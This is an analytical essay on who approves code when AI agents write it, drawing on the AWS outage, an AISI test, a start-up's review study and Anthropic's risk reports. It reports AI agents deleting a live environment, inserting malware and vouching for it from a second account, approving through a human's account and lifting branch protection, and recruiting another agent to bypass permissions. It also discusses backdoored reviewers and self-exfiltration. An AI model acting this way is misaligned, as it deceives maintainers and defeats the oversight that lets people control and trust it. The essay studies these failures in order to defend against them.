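The two explanations of the December outage are easier to reconcile. The misconfigured role allowed the harmful change to go through, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent decided to make it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is true of the permissions, since an engineer with that role could presumably have deleted the environment herself. But an engineer who types the command to delete a live system knows what she is about to do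 and may reconsider. If she hands the problem to an agent, she may learn of its plan only after the agent has carried it out.

### Inherited permissions

When an agent works with an engineer's credentials, the system checks the engineer's permissions. If she can change production without anyone else's approval, so can the agent. Companies sometimes give experienced staff broad access for emergencies and trust them to use it rarely. An agent that inherits this access may use it on a routine task because that is the shortest way to finish.

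GitLab's composite identity limits an agent to its own role or the requester's, whichever is more restrictive. At AWS, this would have helped only if Kiro's own role had not allowed it to delete the environment. Even then, it would not have provided a second party for the changes Kiro could still make.

Amazon emphasised that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, but the request goes to the developer using it, whose approval does not add a second party.

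The people who request an agent's work also don't check it reliably. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. Amazon had meanwhile given its staff a reason to hand more work to Kiro. Its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

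Requiring approval for pull requests might not have prevented the outage, since an agent with direct access to production can bypass that step. Amazon's remedy addresses the problem more directly because it covers production access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

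The remedy still depends on who counts as a "peer" and whether the rule covers an agent's access, neither of which Amazon specified, as The Stack noted. If the agent counts as the requester and the engineer who started it counts as its peer, one human can satisfy the rule. Even a genuine peer can miss a dangerous change, as the human who approved Vercel's faulty redirect did.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off in March 2026?

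Amazon has confirmed the peer review rule at AWS, but it denies a separate rule that newspapers reported a few weeks later. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. The Financial Times then reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

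*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. Amazon also published a statement on March 11 saying it was false that the company had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". The reported sign-off rule is therefore disputed and has not been established as Amazon policy.

Amazon seems to have made some changes harder to release. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

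Extra friction is compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change to those systems, made with or without AI. The reported sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with the denial. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI had to do with the incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about them. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

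Even by Amazon's account, a rule about "AI-assisted" changes would be difficult to apply, because the engineer acted on the advice personally and a colleague looking at the change might not have known that AI was involved. The reported rule also would not have covered senior engineers. A senior engineer with broad permissions could still have let an agent use those permissions without asking anyone, which is the danger that the AWS outage had exposed.

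### The agent that endorsed its own change

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

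In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that it apparently believed was connected to its task. The agent opened a pull request and pressed the maintainer to accept it. When someone objected, the agent used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification", according to an illustration in AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) described on his blog. SLSA had already warned about one actor using several accounts, though its warning was mainly about people.

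The second account had no prior connection to the project. Its endorsement would not have satisfied a rule that counted only approvals from accounts with write permission, which GitHub's settings allow. The endorsement was meant to persuade the humans who could merge the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student who had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

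According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the change, but SC Media reports that an outsider without approval power raised the alarm. Demir's most useful step was to run the code, which gave him evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion. AISI also reports that the agent tried to manipulate other AI systems with hidden instructions, so an AI reviewer with approval power could have been another target.

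Such behaviour was uncommon in the test. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. But the rate differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

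These shares are not estimates of how often a coding agent would do this at work, because AISI had removed safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and some behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

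AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic (2026) plans to assess the transcripts itself.

The two cases call for different precautions. At AWS, requiring another person's approval for production changes would have given a human the chance to stop the agent. In the open-source project, a rule that only counted accounts would have made the false endorsement more useful. A maintainer there needs to know that the author does not control the approver, an issue that did not arise at AWS.

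### Approving through a colleague's account

*Who Approved This?* describes a start-up, Bashi AI, where agents inherited a person's power to approve changes. The company's technical lead, Adam Manji, who wrote the paper, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own GitHub account. The company required approval from an account other than that of the change's author.

From October 3 to October 16, 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main branch met this requirement, excluding those from a bot that updates packages. But 71 of them (27%) met it only because an agent had submitted an approval through Manji's account. In at least 57 of the 71, an agent had also worked on the change, so possibly neither of the two people GitHub recorded as agreeing had read the code.

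Manji does not conclude that 71 human decisions were missing. In some cases he had made the decision and an agent passed it on, while in others he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which were which. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. The paper is evidence that a control failed, but it does not report that any of the changes caused an outage or a security breach.

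The agents also inherited his account's administrator powers. On September 25, before the company began working under the rule consistently, one agent session lifted it for administrators. That session and its helper agents merged nine unapproved changes, then restored the rule about two hours later. Written instructions were not enough without limits on the agents' permissions. In August, an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

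In another case, a human reviewer did make a decision, but the agents' workflow dropped the condition attached to it. An engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer could have kept the condition from being lost by requesting changes instead of approving.

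Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts but says this is not enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. He also proposes naming only people as code owners, requiring a code owner's approval, and letting only people change the protection settings. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not yet made these changes, and its agents were still working through Manji's account.

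## How do AI developers review code written by their own models?

Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80% of the company's new code and approves some of it. In April 2026, Anthropic described human review as the rule for its shared codebases. By August, one of its security chiefs had written that the company was reserving human review for "regulated or truly critical code", but he did not specify which code that included.

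### Code that guards its own author

An AI developer's code determines who can copy a model's weights, which data go into training and how safety tests are scored. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring and filters. A shop that miscalculates refunds can pay customers back, but an AI developer can't recall stolen weights.

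The model that writes this code could itself be a danger. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic considered whether a model might use its position as a programmer to do harm that nobody had asked for. It examined six ways this could happen, including planting a backdoor to help a later model, corrupting future models' training data, and copying itself out of the company's systems. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists eight from the August edition, which added undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. The assessment does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people, which are the usual reasons for two-person review.

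Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low in April, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The main reason was the British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 endorsed its own malicious change from a second account.

These ratings depend partly on human review. In April, Anthropic wrote that serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and humans were heavily involved in reviewing what they did. It expected more risk if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. Letting Claude approve code therefore weakens one of the assumptions behind the lower-risk case, that humans are heavily involved in review.

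### From assistant to approver

Claude began as a helper in code review. In May 2025, Anthropic described new protections for the repositories that held model weights and security infrastructure. The company required extra reviews for some changes, made engineers sign their commits cryptographically, and gave particular teams ownership of critical files. Claude helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and recheck small updates to already approved pull requests.

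In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated a general rule: "Code is reviewed by humans before being integrated in shared Anthropic codebases." A Claude model also checked changes for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. The April update repeated the rule word for word, but the rule covered only some research code, along with the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for infrastructure or developing models. This could matter if unreviewed research code runs a safety experiment.

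In March, Anthropic began selling a version of its internal AI reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company used the system on nearly every pull request, but that approval was "still a human call". The product's documentation, *Code Review*, also says its findings neither approve nor block a change.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that several AI reviewers examine each pull request and that Claude reviews and merges some code itself. Anthropic logs the reasons for every approval, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. Clinton reports that an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code.

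Clinton also writes that human engineers are "owning final approval", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. If a human approved every change before it was merged, Anthropic would have little reason to reserve human review for critical code. He may mean that engineers remain responsible for what Claude merges, or that they give final approval only in some codebases. The second reading fits his statement that entire codebases have strict human approval processes.

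The April rule may have gone out of date within months. The code for developing models may also be in one of the codebases where humans must still approve changes. Anthropic probably counts the code protecting its weights as "truly critical", but outsiders can't confirm this from Clinton's description.

The volume of code gave Anthropic a strong reason to change the rule. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers review one another's work at the same speed as before, someone who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would now need eight. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude.

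### What Claude's reviews catch

The share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines, and engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a production service, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem themselves.

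Like the acceptance rates of other AI reviewers, these figures don't show how many faults the reviewer misses.

In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The code's authors had missed all of these bugs, so this is a real gain, but about two thirds would still have reached customers. The bugs came from a consumer product, so the reviewer might do better or worse on code that controls access to model weights.

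Clinton argues that several narrowly focused reviewers are better than one because they "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions probably do make them notice different things, but if they all run on Claude, they can still make the same mistakes because of the underlying model, as repeated reviews by one model did in the experiments on correlated errors.

Anthropic tests its AI reviewers against sabotage, which the companies that published revert rates mostly did not do. A new reviewer first posts comments for humans to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton does not report how often the team succeeds. In an early pilot of a different tool, an AI supervisor that watched employees' Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions containing subtle attacks. This is only a rough indication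 of how well a reviewer would do. The reviewer's rate could well be lower, because it may see only the finished change, while the supervisor could see the steps that led to each action.

### Would a human approver do better?

Anthropic has evidence that people are poor at approving an agent's work as it happens. In February it reported that most of its Claude Code users automatically approved the agent's edits. It also found that people were bad at catching harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless.

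Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which people and auto mode, where software decides whether a command may run, each had the chance to stop the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The results below follow from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode stopped 89% of the commands, and the testers stopped 13.6%. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, so the testers' misses were largely independent of the software's. Yet the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, because they caught so few commands overall. An independent second reviewer adds protection only if it is also paying attention. The testers' attention also faded during a session, and the share of commands they blocked fell from about 17%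 early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is a vendor's test of its own product, and approving commands one after another is more tedious than reviewing a finished pull request. The testers were also more like requesters supervising their own agents than colleagues responsible for the code. The results are therefore a good argument against counting a requester's approval clicks as review, but a weaker one against asking a security engineer to read a few critical changes each week.

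### A human for the weights, but not always for the code

Anthropic applies a stricter two-person rule to its model weights. In 2025, Anthropic said that an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second party. The permission expires automatically. The 2026 reports specify that the second party is "a second employee", which rules out a copy of Claude. According to ai.rud.is, the control was still on Anthropic's list in August, but the company had redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

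The 2025 report also required outside partners that run Anthropic's models to have "multi-party code review" but did not define "party". Anthropic presumably meant people, since Claude was then only assisting human reviewers, but a partner could now try to satisfy the requirement with an AI reviewer.

Anthropic says its security programme incorporates standards from NIST's SP 800-53 and uses SLSA's framework to verify signatures when it builds software. But a company can follow parts of both without adopting NIST's dual authorisation or SLSA's Level 4 for source code, and still let an AI approve changes.

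Anthropic says its current protections for model weights are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. A second party would be most useful against these employees. Clinton writes that Anthropic treats its agents as a new type of insider threat, and the April update acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive access. An agent with enough access could resemble the insiders that the protections are not designed to stop.

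### Getting things done without a merge

Code review can stop only the changes that go through it. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures in its live systems. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't change code. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to fix the code. A human reviewer stopped the change.

Each agent had its own account and limited permissions, but one could still get the other to act for it. If the second agent had been an AI reviewer that could approve code, the first might have tried to persuade it to do so. Clinton concluded that a company must count access to other agents as part of an agent's permissions.

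ai.rud.is recounts another incident, which had no review step. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because the agents were not monitored. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

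OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. These measures make it harder for a model to bypass review, but they don't determine who must approve a change to OpenAI's code, and no one can infer OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's approval rules from Anthropic's.

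### A change to the code that guards the weights

Suppose Priya is an engineer at an AI developer with a rule like Anthropic's. Nobody there can open the weights without a second employee's approval, which expires after four hours. Copying the weights to a new data centre takes six hours, so the transfer keeps failing. Priya asks the company's model to write code that lets employees renew their access during long transfers.

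The model writes code that lets anyone with valid access renew it for another four hours, any number of times, without new approval from a second employee. Someone approved for one transfer can now keep access for months.

Nobody has opened the weights yet, so the rule for opening them does not apply. The only protection is the review of Priya's change, and one bad approval weakens every later check on access. It would make little sense to require two humans each time someone opens the weights but none to change the code that enforces that requirement.

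A similar problem affects limits on the model's own powers. In April, Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage Anthropic's access controls. That restriction is much less useful if a model can write the code for those controls and a copy of that model can approve it.

Suppose that a second copy of the model reviews Priya's change in a fresh session. The code renews access during long transfers, which matches the change's description. One passing test confirms that a transfer can continue past four hours, and another confirms that nobody can get access in the first place without a second employee.

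The copy could still catch the mistake by checking how often someone may renew. Review by a copy serves the rule's purpose of catching mistakes better than it serves the other three. But the copy might also make the same assumption as the author, that an employee who has been approved once stays approved. For a more independent check, the company's security team could write a test that fails whenever anyone keeps access for more than eight hours without a new approval. That test would catch the missing limit even if both copies overlooked it. Anthropic runs tests of this general kind, for example to check that two machines that should not communicate can't.

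How well the copy can stop a harmful change depends on where the harm comes from. If Priya wants to steal the weights, the copy can obstruct her, as long as she can't edit its instructions or keep asking until it approves. A colleague might also know that no six-hour transfer was planned.

Review by a second copy of the model gives much weaker protection if the model is the source of the harm. Suppose an attacker had slipped examples into its training data that taught it to loosen access controls whenever it worked on them. Anthropic expects narrow backdoors of this kind to be especially hard to find in testing. The reviewing copy has the same weights, so it has the same backdoor. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, a single attack on the training data could corrupt both keyholders. The reviewing copy might still object, because reviewing code may not trigger the backdoor as writing it does,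 but the company could not count on that.

A model other than the one that wrote the code would be a more independent reviewer. In April, Anthropic's automatic check of pull requests used Claude Opus 4.6, while employees were already making heavy use of the newer Mythos Preview. An older model has different weights, but it is a less capable reviewer and may have learned from some of the same data. A model from another company would probably be more independent still, though an AI developer may be unwilling to show a competitor the code that protects its weights.

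If the weights later leak, the copy's record of what it checked and why it approved the change will help investigators see how the change got in. They will have more trouble working out who is responsible for the decision that renewals needed no second approval, because Priya asked only for longer transfers, and whoever allowed the AI to approve changes to that file never saw this one.

The review also doesn't teach anyone how the code works, which could be a serious problem in an emergency. If the security team notices a suspicious transfer at night, someone has to know that renewals exist and how to switch them off. The team could ask the model to explain the code, but would have little reason to trust the answer if it suspected the model of causing the leak.
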